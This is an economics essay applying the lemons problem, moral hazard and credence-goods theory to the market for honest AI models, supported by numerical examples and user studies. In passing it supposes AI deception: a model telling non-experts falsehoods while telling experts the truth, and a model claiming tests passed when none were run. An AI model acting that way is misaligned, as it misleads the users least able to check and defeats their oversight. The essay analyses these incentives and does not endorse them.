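# Information Asymmetry and the Lemons Problem in Markets for Truthful AI

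## The lemons problem and how it applies to AI answers

Information asymmetry means that the seller of a product knows more about its quality than the buyer does. Its best-known consequence is the lemons problem, in which buyers who cannot tell a good product from a bad one offer the same price for both, and that price may be too low to keep the good one on sale. Economists first developed the idea for used cars and insurance, and have since applied it to medicine, repairs and many other markets.

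AI models that answer questions are an obvious candidate for the lemons problem. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease usually does not know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong one. The company that trains and sells the model may have spent a great deal, or next to nothing, on getting it to say only what it believes and to admit what it does not know. If users cannot see the difference, they will not pay for it, and a company that invests in honesty earns little in return.

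Stated this loosely, the argument would also imply that nobody can sell a decent used car, which is false. How much of it applies to AI depends on the details of the original argument.

### Akerlof's used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) set out to explain why a car that has just left the showroom sells for much less than a new one. An owner who has driven a car for a while has a fair idea whether it is a good one or a lemon, the American word for a car that turns out bad. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. The owner of a good car would therefore get less than it is worth, and most of the cars that come up for sale are lemons.

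Akerlof built a small model to show how bad this can get. One group of people owns all the cars, whose quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x*, while people in the other group, who own no cars, value it at 1.5 times *x*. Every car is therefore worth more to a buyer than to its owner, and all of them should be sold. But suppose buyers can't tell the quality of individual cars. At any price *p* up to 2, owners sell only cars worth no more than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car is then worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners withdraw the best remaining cars and the average quality falls in proportion. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold at any price, and the two groups together lose, on average,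 half a unit of value per car. Akerlof considered this loss of honest business the major cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheats take from buyers.

This result depends on owners knowing more about their cars than buyers do. If owners knew as little as buyers, every owner would value her car at the average, 1, every buyer would value it at 1.5, and the cars would sell at some price in between. Akerlof gives this case only a few lines, but it matters a lot for AI.

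When hidden quality drives good products out of a market, economists call the process adverse selection. Akerlof's own figures came from medical insurance, where the customer knows more than the insurer. A 1956 survey found that 63 per cent of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31 per cent of those over 65. A company that raises its premium to match the risk of older customers loses the healthy ones and keeps the sick. The figures are only suggestive, because the most common policies were group policies that came with a job, and fewer people over 65 had jobs. Nearly a third of people over 65 were still insured, so the market had not collapsed. The total collapse in Akerlof's simple model is the extreme case, and he said he chose cars because they are easy to understand, not for their realism.

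### Truthful models and honest models

To apply the same argument to AI, we have to say what the hidden quality is. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two candidates. A truthful model states only what is true, while an honest model states only what it believes. An honest model can still be wrong, for example if it mistakes a plane for a bird and reports a bird. An honest model is certain to be truthful if it is also "undeluded", the paper's term for having only true beliefs.

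No system can be perfectly truthful across many statements, so Evans and colleagues call a model truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and especially avoids those that a model of its time should have recognised as likely to be false. They also point out that a model that makes no statements meets both conditions, so neither is worth much unless the model is also useful.

They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard. An examiner can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty requires finding out what the model believes. A developer who wanted to escape that check could build a system whose beliefs are hard to identify. An honesty standard also has a loophole, because if training rewards both honesty and a false statement, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

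The distinction between truthfulness and honesty also matters for the lemons argument, because honesty is harder for users to observe. A user who catches a false answer learns that the model was wrong, but not whether it believed what it said. Honesty is still valuable to her even when the model is fallible, because an honest model doesn't claim to be certain when it is unsure.

### The argument with numbers

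Suppose two AI models look the same to users. The honest one is worth 30 dollars a month to a user and costs its developer 20 to supply, while the dishonest one is worth 10 and costs 5. These figures are illustrative and assume that developers can charge as much as users are willing to pay. If users could tell the models apart, both would find buyers, and the honest one would create more value, 10 dollars a month compared with 5.

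Now suppose users know the share of honest models on the market, *q*, but not which models are honest. Any given model is worth 30 to them with probability *q* and 10 otherwise, so they will pay 10 + 20*q*.

| Share of honest models | Price users will pay | Honest developer's margin | Dishonest developer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 15 | −5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
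| 0.75 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 25 |

Honest developers cover their costs only if *q* is at least one half. Below that, they lose money on every user and leave the market. Their exit lowers *q* and therefore the price, until only dishonest models remain and sell for 10. Trade continues because, with only two grades of product, the price cannot fall below 10. Users still get a product worth what they pay, but the market loses the extra 5 dollars a month of value that honest models would have created.

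The honest model's developer might leave the market only because the model costs more to supply (20) than the dishonest one is worth (10). If the honest model cost 9 to supply, its developer would stay at any value of *q*.

The right-hand column shows a different problem. In every row, the dishonest developer makes 15 more than the honest one. A developer with a healthy business at *q* = 0.75 would earn more by dropping its work on honesty, and if every developer did this, *q* would fall to zero without any of them leaving the market. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning a seller's incentive to lower quality when buyers cannot observe the change. It differs from adverse selection, in which each seller's quality is fixed and only who stays in the market changes. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a version of moral hazard among AI agents that hire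 one another. A provider swaps the model behind an unchanged listing without telling its customers, and the service can get worse from one week to the next.

A developer that becomes honest raises the average, but it can still lose money because most of the gain goes to its competitors. Suppose there are ten developers with equal numbers of users, and five are honest, so the price is 20. If one of the other five becomes honest, the price rises to 22. That developer spends 15 more per user and takes in 2 more, so it loses 13 per user. Its nine competitors also take in 2 more per user without changing anything. Counting one user from each developer, revenue rises by 20 and costs rise by 15, so the industry as a whole gains. Akerlof says at the start of his article that where buyers judge by an average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group.

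### Search, experience and credence goods

A driver who buys a lemon soon finds out, but whether AI users ever learn that an answer was bad depends on what kind of good an answer is. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only after buying. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs are a standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that after the repair and the bill, the customer still worries that he may have paid for work that the expert never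 did or that he never needed.

A chatbot has qualities of all these kinds. Users can judge its speed and tone after five minutes on a free plan, and they can find out whether its code runs by trying it. Most readers will never learn whether its summary of a medical trial left out the one finding that mattered, and it is even harder to learn whether the chatbot left it out knowingly. The lemons argument applies to the credence part of the product, and the size of that part depends on who is asking and about what.

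Nelson thought that buyers' main power over a seller of experience goods is the decision whether to buy again, and he worked out when that power is enough to keep an advertisement true. It is enough if believing the claim brings the seller no extra profit on first sales, or if the seller can make the claim true at no cost. The claim that Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs meets this test, but the claim that it is the most soothing remedy does not, because its makers would have reason to say so even if it were the least soothing. A developer's claim that its model is the most honest available also fails the test, since people who believe it subscribe and making it true costs money. Nelson was also discussing goods whose quality buyers eventually discover, whereas buyers of AI answers may never find out whether the answers were true.

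Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, modelled a lemons market in which some people are averse to misrepresenting a product. They found that the presence of these honest people makes trade more likely only under a traceability condition that prevents arbitrage.

### The case for leaving it to the market

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Evans and colleagues considered the optimistic reply that customers will want truthful models, so companies will compete to build them and to demonstrate that they have. On this view, the competition will make customers notice truthfulness and want it more, and high standards will spread without anyone pushing for them. Evans and colleagues find this somewhat plausible but give reasons to doubt that it is inevitable.

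One is that customers may not care enough about truthfulness. Where there is no social expectation that AI should tell the truth, people may not choose a model for its honesty. In the example above, users might then value the honest model at, say, 13 instead of 30. Because it costs 20 to supply, it would go unsold even if every user could identify it. This would not be a lemons problem, because the market would be giving customers what they want.

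Even customers who care about truthfulness may get less of it than they should, because part of the benefit goes to other people. Research into building truthful systems is a public good, which rivals can use without paying for it, and a truthful answer adds to a general trust that benefits people outside the conversation. This would also hold if users had full information. Akerlof's argument appears only in the passage's last reason, that consumers may not detect every falsehood, "in which case they cannot easily pay to avoid them".

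These reasons often occur together, but they call for different responses. Better information, for instance through the certification that Evans and colleagues propose, would let careful users pay for honesty, but it would do little about indifferent users and nothing about benefits that go to third parties.

The paper also offers an analogy with corruption. Competition has not reliably eliminated it, even though customers would presumably rather deal with companies that are not corrupt. The extent of corruption varies a great deal from country to country, and in many places the norms against it are weak. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that market forces must succeed, and Evans and colleagues claim no more than that. But some countries do keep corruption low, and the analogy doesn't help us guess whether AI will resemble those countries or the more corrupt ones.

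### How an AI model differs from a used car

A mechanic's inspection covers a single used car, whereas one careful test of an AI model can inform all of the millions of people who use it. This should help buyers. However, Evans and colleagues point out that conversational systems can adapt to the user, so a model could mislead people who know little about a subject while telling experts the truth. The experts, who are best able to expose falsehoods, would then never see them. The silent swap that Mittal describes is another limit, because a test of the old model may not apply to its replacement.

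Selling one product to millions also lowers the cost of honesty per user, because much of that cost is research and training, which a developer pays for once. With enough users, the cost per user of supplying the honest model could fall below the 10 dollars that a dishonest one is worth. Honest developers would then have no reason to leave the market, though they would still save money by being less honest.

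Mittal describes what is probably the closest parallel in AI to Akerlof's car market, public directories where AI agents (models equipped with tools for carrying out tasks) advertise their skills to other agents. The many sellers vary widely in quality, but a listing shows only that a skill is on offer. In Mittal's example, an agent preparing a contract review passes the indemnification clauses to another agent, which runs on a smaller and cheaper model. The second agent returns a fluent but wrong summary, and nothing in the exchange reveals the error. Such errors compound along a chain of delegation. If three agents are each right 85 per cent of the time, the final answer is right about 61 per cent of the time. The paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements. It makes a good case that these directories have the structure of a lemons market, but leaves open whether low-quality agents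 have driven out better ones in any of them.

Akerlof's seller knows the quality of the car, but it is much less clear that a developer knows how honest its model is. Evans and colleagues warn that training a system on feedback such as clicks could produce falsehoods optimised for their effect, possibly without the developer knowing. Mittal treats an agent's typical failure as the faithful report of a mistaken belief, which is slightly at odds with the same paper's premise that the provider knows the true quality and the caller does not. Developers do still know some things that users don't, including how much they spent on honesty, which tests they ran, the results, and which tests they decided not to run. Akerlof's case of shared ignorance, in which the good models would stay on sale, therefore does not quite apply. The information hidden from users is largely about the developer's effort,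 and hidden effort leads to moral hazard.

Many people pay nothing for the models they use. In the lemons problem, distrustful buyers offer a lower price, but free users who distrust a model can only rely on it less or go elsewhere. Unless these users later become paying customers or bring in advertising revenue, the company earns nothing back from what it spends on being honest with them.

I think the most important difference is that an AI subscription bundles honesty with abilities that users can see.

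Suppose that both models also write code and draft letters, which is worth 40 dollars a month to the user and costs either developer 10 dollars to supply. Users will now pay 50 + 20*q* dollars. Even if every other model is dishonest, the honest developer takes in 50 dollars against costs of 30 and stays in business. Its dishonest competitor takes in the same 50 dollars against costs of 15. The threshold of one half no longer applies and neither developer exits, but the dishonest developer still earns 15 dollars more per user.

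The argument so far assumes that users correctly estimate how many models are honest, but they may not. Suppose they believe nine models in ten are honest when only three in ten are. In the original example, without the visible abilities, they would pay 28 for something worth 16 on average. The honest developer would make 8 per user, so it would have no reason to leave. Over-trusting buyers don't discount the price enough to cause adverse selection. Moral hazard remains, and it is severe, because the dishonest developer makes 23 per user at the users' expense.

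The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* describes a case of this sort, in which an insect repellent is too weak for insects to notice. Consumers think they are getting a bargain but are wasting their money, and the sellers make no profit because competition drives the price down to cost. If AI developers whose models look alike also fought a price war, the price in the example could fall below 20. The honest developer would then have to leave after all, because users would wrongly believe that its cheaper rivals were just as good.

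### The objection from growth

The blog post *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024) defends the strong version of the lemons argument for AI. It argues that users cannot judge the quality of a language model and should therefore assume that any given model is poor. In its account, users will pay only what a poor model is worth, developers of good models will drop out because those models cost more to train and run, and "the market for high-quality LLMs fails".

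Two years later the market has not failed, and companies that build expensive models are not leaving it for lack of customers. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at 6 billion dollars for 2024 and over 20 billion for 2025. The Business Times reported a figure above 40 billion in August 2026 (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Axios reported nearly 70 billion in September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), but its sources were unnamed, so that figure deserves some caution. Reuters reported that Anthropic had passed 65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

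The post is wrong about what buyers should pay when they cannot tell products apart. They should pay for the average product, which is as bad as the worst only once the good sellers have left. In the example, the good sellers leave if fewer than half the models are honest and users are paying only for honesty. The post also refers to quality in general, but users can see much of a model's general quality for themselves.

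Revenue is poor evidence against the weaker version of the argument. People pay for the whole package, so we can't tell from revenue how much they pay for honesty, or whether they are getting any. Revenue would grow if models were honest, but it would also grow, and faster than it should, if users trusted models too much. Used cars sell in large numbers too, and Akerlof's article has a section on the institutions that make this possible, including guarantees, brand names and licences.

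So the lemons argument, adjusted for the differences between AI and cars, predicts too little honesty rather than the end of trade. Chiu and Karni (2020) reached a similar result for credence goods in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. They modelled a competitive market in which customers cannot assess the service they need, either before or after they buy it. They found no equilibrium without fraud, and the fraud persists while customers keep buying.

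The prediction covers only honesty that costs a developer something. Evans and colleagues remark that saying true things is often useful, so some truthfulness comes with a more capable model at no extra cost, and developers have no reason to hold it back. A developer may also pay for honesty out of conviction. The shortfall is in the honesty that neither of these provides, and its size depends on how much of a model's dishonesty users can detect for themselves and how much effort or money that takes.

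## What users can and cannot check

Verification cost is the time, money or expertise a user needs to find out whether an answer is right. It ranges from a few seconds to more than any user could provide. The table is ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Kind of answer | What a check takes | When the user learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Seconds with a calculator | Before use |
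| Code | Minutes to run it | Before use if it fails, later or never if it runs but is subtly wrong |
| Fact with a public source | Minutes of searching | Before use, if she looks |
| Medical or legal advice | A fee and a wait for a professional opinion | Sometimes after use, often never |
| Forecast | Impossible beforehand, free once the date has passed | After use |
| A model's statement about itself | Records or technical access that users rarely have | Almost never |

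Even easy checks can miss errors. With a calculator, a user can check the arithmetic behind a mortgage payment, but not whether the model used the right formula. A payroll script that rounds a tax the wrong way can run for months before anyone notices. Public facts take longer to check because the user has to find a source she trusts, and a link in the answer saves her time only if she opens it.

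A user who asks a model for medical or legal advice is in much the same position as a garage's customer, and often cannot judge the advice even after following it. Most colds clear up by themselves, so a patient who follows useless advice about one usually recovers and may well credit the advice. A tenant who gets a wrong explanation of a clause in her lease finds out only if the clause leads to a dispute. She could pay a solicitor to read it, but she probably asked the model because she wanted to avoid that fee.

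A forecast is easy to check once the date has passed, but a single result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that interest rates will fall and they don't, the model may still be excellent, because events given a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Judging the model takes dozens of forecasts, and few people keep a record of that many.

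A model's statements about itself include claims that it has read the whole document, is sure of its answer, or recommends a product on its merits. A user can occasionally catch a false one, such as a claim that tests passed when the log shows that none were run. An examiner with many answers can also test whether those given with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. But a user with only one answer can check very little, which is another reason why honesty is harder to observe than truthfulness.

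### When a check pays

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *p*, relying on a wrong answer would cost the user *L*, and a check costs *c*. If a check always finds the error in time, it saves her *pL* on average, so she should check only when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a model gives false answers 4 per cent of the time, and a user who values her time at 20 dollars an hour needs three minutes to check an answer. Each check uses 1 dollar of her time, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer would cost her more than 25 dollars. Very few everyday questions have that much at stake. A wrong date in a pub argument costs her nothing, and a poor restaurant recommendation might cost 10 dollars. A wrong drug dose could cost her thousands, so checking is worthwhile even if she has to pay a pharmacist.

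If a check finds only half of all errors, the threshold doubles to 50 dollars. It also doubles if the model improves so that only 2 per cent of its answers are false. Better models therefore give users less reason to check, and a user who stops checking would be slow to notice if the model later got worse.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 per cent said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13 per cent said they always did. About a quarter checked rarely or never. Their reasons closely match the terms of the rule. Some used AI only for unimportant things (a low *L*), some trusted it (a low *p*), and some said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time (a high *c*). These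 figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so the true rate of checking is probably lower.

If each user checks only when it is sensible for her, users will check less than would be best for them as a group, because the rule counts only the checker's own loss. When she catches a model in a falsehood and tells others, they benefit too, and the developer has more reason to be careful, but she does all the work of checking. The obvious place for a developer to spend less on honesty is in the answers that hardly anyone checks.

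Users could check far more efficiently if models flagged their doubtful answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) do this, using both clear questions and questions that left out something essential. Of the wrong answers, 75.3 per cent contained no hedge, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three quarters of the errors. A user who was given one right and one wrong answer, and judged only by the hedging, would identify the wrong one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The incomplete questions make this a harder test than ordinary use, and the best commercial models may hedge more usefully.

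Users can also check an answer with little effort by asking the question again. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) examined four models' wrong answers to trivia questions and sorted them by whether they changed when the model answered several times. Repetition exposes "flickering" errors, which changed from one attempt to the next. A user who asks twice will take "ghost" errors as confirmed, because the model repeated the same wrong answer.

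### How well users spot errors

The rule assumes that users have a fair idea of *p*. To form one, they would need to notice at least some errors in passing, and their own accounts suggest that they notice mainly the clumsy ones. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 per cent of participants said they had encountered hallucinations (plausible but false output). Of these, 58 per cent named poor content quality as the main sign. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), an interview study about ChatGPT, most participants thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they already knew. One looked for odd wording. These methods don't help users spot a well-written error on an unfamiliar subject, and people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject. Kelley and colleagues raise the same worry about the 11 per cent of their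 respondents who said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew.

Even experts can miss errors in AI answers when they are not prompted to look for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any specific type of hallucination. They rarely caught false citation details, and one expert did so only because the mistake was in the expert's own name. When they reviewed the answers again with a list of possible errors, hallucinations were among the problems they found most often. They evidently knew enough to find the errors but had not looked for them. The study is too small for its percentages to mean much, but it suggests that attention to possible errors is a large part of the effort of verification.

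*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make users stop and examine AI-written plans and drafts. Users given a prompt about assumptions judged most accurately whether the work contained errors, while those given a what-if prompt did slightly worse than users with no prompt.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on what happens when AI advice is wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which a model trained mostly on text tends to get wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a later experiment, people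 without AI got 28 per cent of the questions right and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100, while people with AI got 10 per cent right and rated their confidence at 76.

Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. When they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice less often and got 17 per cent right, but their confidence hardly changed.

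Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Overall, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. In one experiment, half the participants received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that this raised rejection of faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the figures don't separate their effects.

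These acceptance rates don't measure how often AI misleads people in daily life, because the researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong far more often than a good model normally is. Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that failed on nearly all their film questions, and report that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were frequently correct on all but the hardest. Someone used to a model that is usually right has good reason to accept its answers without much thought, and under the rule she should do so when the stakes are low. The worrying result for the lemons argument is that users with a very bad adviser felt surer of their answers than users with no adviser, so their satisfaction was no guide to the adviser's quality.

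### Learning from repeated use

Users might learn if they dealt with the same adviser for longer. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested this in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* with 1,263 people, who each played 16 rounds of an estimation task. In each round, participants guessed the number of dots in an image, which had between 942 and 3,084, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. Both guesses earned more money the closer they were to the true number.

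The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas at the edges of the image and scaled the result up to the whole. The dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were always too low. Participants needed no special knowledge to notice this, and each could compare the algorithm's estimate with their own guess. Some noticed, but most did not, and in every round the revised guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's estimate than the initial guesses were. The paper concluded that people could not verify the algorithm's quality even after using it, and that its advice therefore resembles a credence good.

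The four groups of participants differed in the help they received. The revised paper, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), reports average errors on a logarithmic scale. These are converted below to factors, where a factor of 2 means a guess of half or twice the true number.

| Help given | Average error of revised guess |
|---|---|
| None | Factor of about 2.5 |
| Explanation of how the algorithm worked | Factor of about 3.5 |
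| Correct answer after each round | Factor of about 1.6 |
| Both | Factor of about 2.2 |

The explanation made people follow the algorithm less, but they had no better figure to use instead. It also led to some absurd guesses, many of them zero. Excluding guesses below 100 makes the harm much smaller, and the 2025 paper claims only that explaining the algorithm did not improve performance and may have hurt it. Revealing the correct answers clearly helped. When people received both the explanation and the correct answers, their performance was statistically no different from that of people who received neither.

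The revision also covers a fifth group of 302 people, which brings the total to 1,565. They received the explanation and the correct answers. In every second round the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm accurate, and participants followed it more closely in those rounds. So people can learn when to trust an algorithm, at least if they see the correct answers and have some idea why it fails.

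The claim about credence goods is weaker than the 2022 title suggests, and it has moved to an appendix in the 2025 paper, with several warnings. Following the algorithm was often sensible, since in the group without help its estimate was closer to the truth than the average initial guess in 14 of the 16 rounds. People made the clearest mistakes when their first guess lay between the algorithm's estimate and the truth and they then moved towards the algorithm. It is also uncertain what participants learned from the correct answers, which showed how good the algorithm was but also gave them a realistic number to start from in the next round. Still, seeing the correct answers was the most effective help in the experiment, and users of credence goods lack it. The tenant with the misread lease may never find out the right answer, whereas a programmer gets similar feedback every time her code fails.

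Even with this kind of feedback, buyers may go on paying too much. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at the University of Osaka in which participants forecast share prices 30 days ahead. Each forecast earned 20 points, less one for each percentage point of error. Participants could buy a second forecast. They named the most they would pay, from 0 to 10 points, and a computer drew a price at random. Anyone who had named at least that price bought the forecast at the price drawn, so no one could gain by understating what it was worth to them.

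In the first experiment, 311 students could buy advice from one of three sources: a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or earlier student participants. On average, they offered 4.97 points for the algorithm's advice, 4.21 for the analysts' and 3.02 for the students'. The algorithm's advice was the least accurate. Its buyers' forecasts improved by 0.07 points, while forecasts made without it improved by 0.50 just from a second attempt. After paying, buyers were 3.08 points worse off with the algorithm's advice, 2.17 with the analysts' and 1.43 with the students'. Any offer above zero for the algorithm's advice would have lost money on average.

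These students had little chance to learn, so the second experiment gave 201 participants 20 rounds with full feedback. After each round they saw the advice, whether or not they had bought it, along with the real price, everyone's errors and how any purchase had affected their earnings. Their offers fell, by about 0.04 points a round for the algorithm's advice, but far too slowly. In the last ten rounds, the algorithm's advice no longer measurably improved their forecasts, largely because their own forecasts had got better, but buyers still paid for it. They adjusted their offers to how much the advice had improved their accuracy and largely ignored whether the improvement was worth the price.

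The result fits the case of over-trusting buyers better than Akerlof's. However, a forecasting algorithm differs from a chatbot, and this one is unusually hard to value because share prices are close to unpredictable.

### Comparing two models

A user who wants to choose the more truthful of two models has to compare their error rates. Suppose that 2 per cent of one model's answers are false and 4 per cent of the other's. She can check any answer perfectly and wants to follow the usual statistical standards. These are a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it is real. The number of answers she must check from each model is about

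(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. The middle term measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference she is looking for. She should expect about 23 false answers from the better model and 46 from the worse one.

This takes just over three years if she checks one answer from each model every day, and more than six if she checks only one answer a day in total. Both developers will have replaced their models long before she finishes. If she stops after 100 answers from each, she can expect two false answers from one model and four from the other, and the worse model will do at least as well as the better one about one time in four.

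Large differences are much easier to find. Telling a model with 2 per cent false answers from one with 20 per cent takes only about 45 answers from each, which a keen user could collect in a few weeks. The comparison gets harder as models improve. Telling 1 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 2,300 answers from each, twice as many as in the earlier comparison, although the worse model is still wrong twice as often. Users can therefore punish a developer whose model is grossly unreliable, but they miss differences between fairly good models.

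An evaluator must check as many answers as a user would, but has a much larger budget. At three minutes each, checking 2,280 answers takes 114 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person. If the questions come with known answers, a computer can mark most of them in an afternoon. The cost is negligible when spread over all the users of either model, though the test would still measure only truthfulness and not honesty.

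## How reputation could reward honesty, and where it fails

A developer whose dishonesty would usually go undetected may still avoid it if a single exposure would do enough damage. Economists developed this theory of deterrence for ordinary products, whose buyers usually discover bad quality eventually. Buyers of AI answers often don't discover it, and they may also see dishonesty where there is none.

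### The reputation premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the hope of repeat business is enough to make a seller keep its promises. They found that the price has to exceed the cost of production by enough that a seller would lose more in future profit by cheating than it would gain. If competition pushed the price down to cost, the seller would have no future profit to lose. A seller's reputation premium is the extra profit it earns because buyers trust it, and loses when they stop.

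New sellers need not compete this profit away. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explains that a new seller of a good product has to sell at a loss until buyers learn to trust it, and the later premium only repays that loss. Klein and Leffler add that spending on advertising a name can signal good intentions, because the seller loses the investment if the name becomes worthless.

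A short calculation shows how large the premium must be. Suppose a trusted developer earns a premium of π a year. Dishonesty would bring it an extra *g* this year, but with probability *d* someone finds out and users never trust it again. This *d* is the detection probability, the chance that dishonesty comes to light and that users blame the developer for it. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar due in a year, so δ = 0.9 means 90 cents. The premiums from next year onwards are worth δπ + δ²π + …, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). Dishonesty puts that sum at risk with probability *d*, so honesty pays when

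*d* × δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*, or π ≥ *g*(1 − δ)/(δ*d*).

The condition is the same whether the developer plans to be dishonest once or every year. At δ = 0.9, the required premium is 0.22*g* when the detection probability *d* is 0.5 and 11*g* when *d* is 0.01.

In the earlier example, an honest developer makes 10 dollars a month per user while users trust it, and a developer that has lost their trust can still make 5 from a dishonest model. The reputation premium is therefore 5 dollars a month, while dishonesty saves the developer 15. Reputation then keeps the developer honest only if *d* is at least one third. If *d* were 0.01, the premium would have to be about 167 dollars a month, but users value the product at only 30.

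The result can change if the model also writes code and drafts letters, depending on what users do when they catch it in a lie. If they stop believing it but keep paying for the code, the developer still loses only 5 dollars a month. If they cancel, the developer loses its whole margin of 40 dollars a month, and a detection probability of about 4 per cent is enough to keep the developer honest.

The condition also assumes that lost trust never returns. If a new model restores it after a year, the developer risks only one year's premium, and at *d* = 0.5 the premium has to be 2.2*g*, ten times as much as when the loss is permanent. Impatience has a similar effect. A developer that doubts it will still be in business next year and puts δ at 0.5 needs a premium of 2*g*, even if lost trust never returns.

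Rasmusen points out another weakness. Buyers in Klein and Leffler's model need to know what the product costs to make, or they can't tell whether the price gives the seller enough profit to deter cheating. AI users have little idea what honesty costs a developer, so they can infer almost nothing about the developer's incentives from the price of a subscription.

### When users blame an honest developer

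Honest models make mistakes too, and users may take a mistake for a lie. Suppose that in any year they wrongly condemn an honest developer with probability *f*. It then keeps their trust from one year to the next with probability 1 − *f*, and its premiums, counted from this year, are worth π/(1 − δ + δ*f*). Dishonesty raises the chance of losing them only from *f* to *d*, so honesty pays when

π ≥ *g*(1 − δ + δ*f*)/(δ(*d* − *f*)).

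| Detection probability *d* | False blame *f* | Premium needed at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.22*g* |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53*g* |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.4*g* |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.1*g* |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No premium is enough |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1*g* |

The incentive to be honest depends mostly on how far detection (*d*) exceeds false blame (*f*). When the two are equal, the developer loses its reputation just as often whether or not it is honest, so honesty earns it nothing. For a given gap, more false blame also weakens the incentive, because a developer that expects to lose its reputation anyway has less reason to protect it. The premium needed is almost five times as large when *d* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.4 as when *d* is 0.1 and *f* is zero, although the gap is 0.1 in both cases.

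For AI, *d* and *f* are probably close together. A user who finds an invented citation sees the same thing whether the model was mistaken or had learned in training to please her. A dishonest developer can call every lie a hallucination, and an honest one can't easily prove that its model's hallucinations are mistakes. *New sources of inaccuracy*, which proposes a framework for studying hallucinations, notes that remedies such as fact-checking often assume an intentional communicator, which hallucinations lack. Evans and colleagues note that legal penalties and social censure for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and that nobody knows how to apply this to AI. They propose condemning falsehoods that a model of its time should have recognised, which avoids the question of intent. This standard would strengthen reputation only if honest developers' models produce clearly fewer such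 falsehoods than dishonest developers' models.

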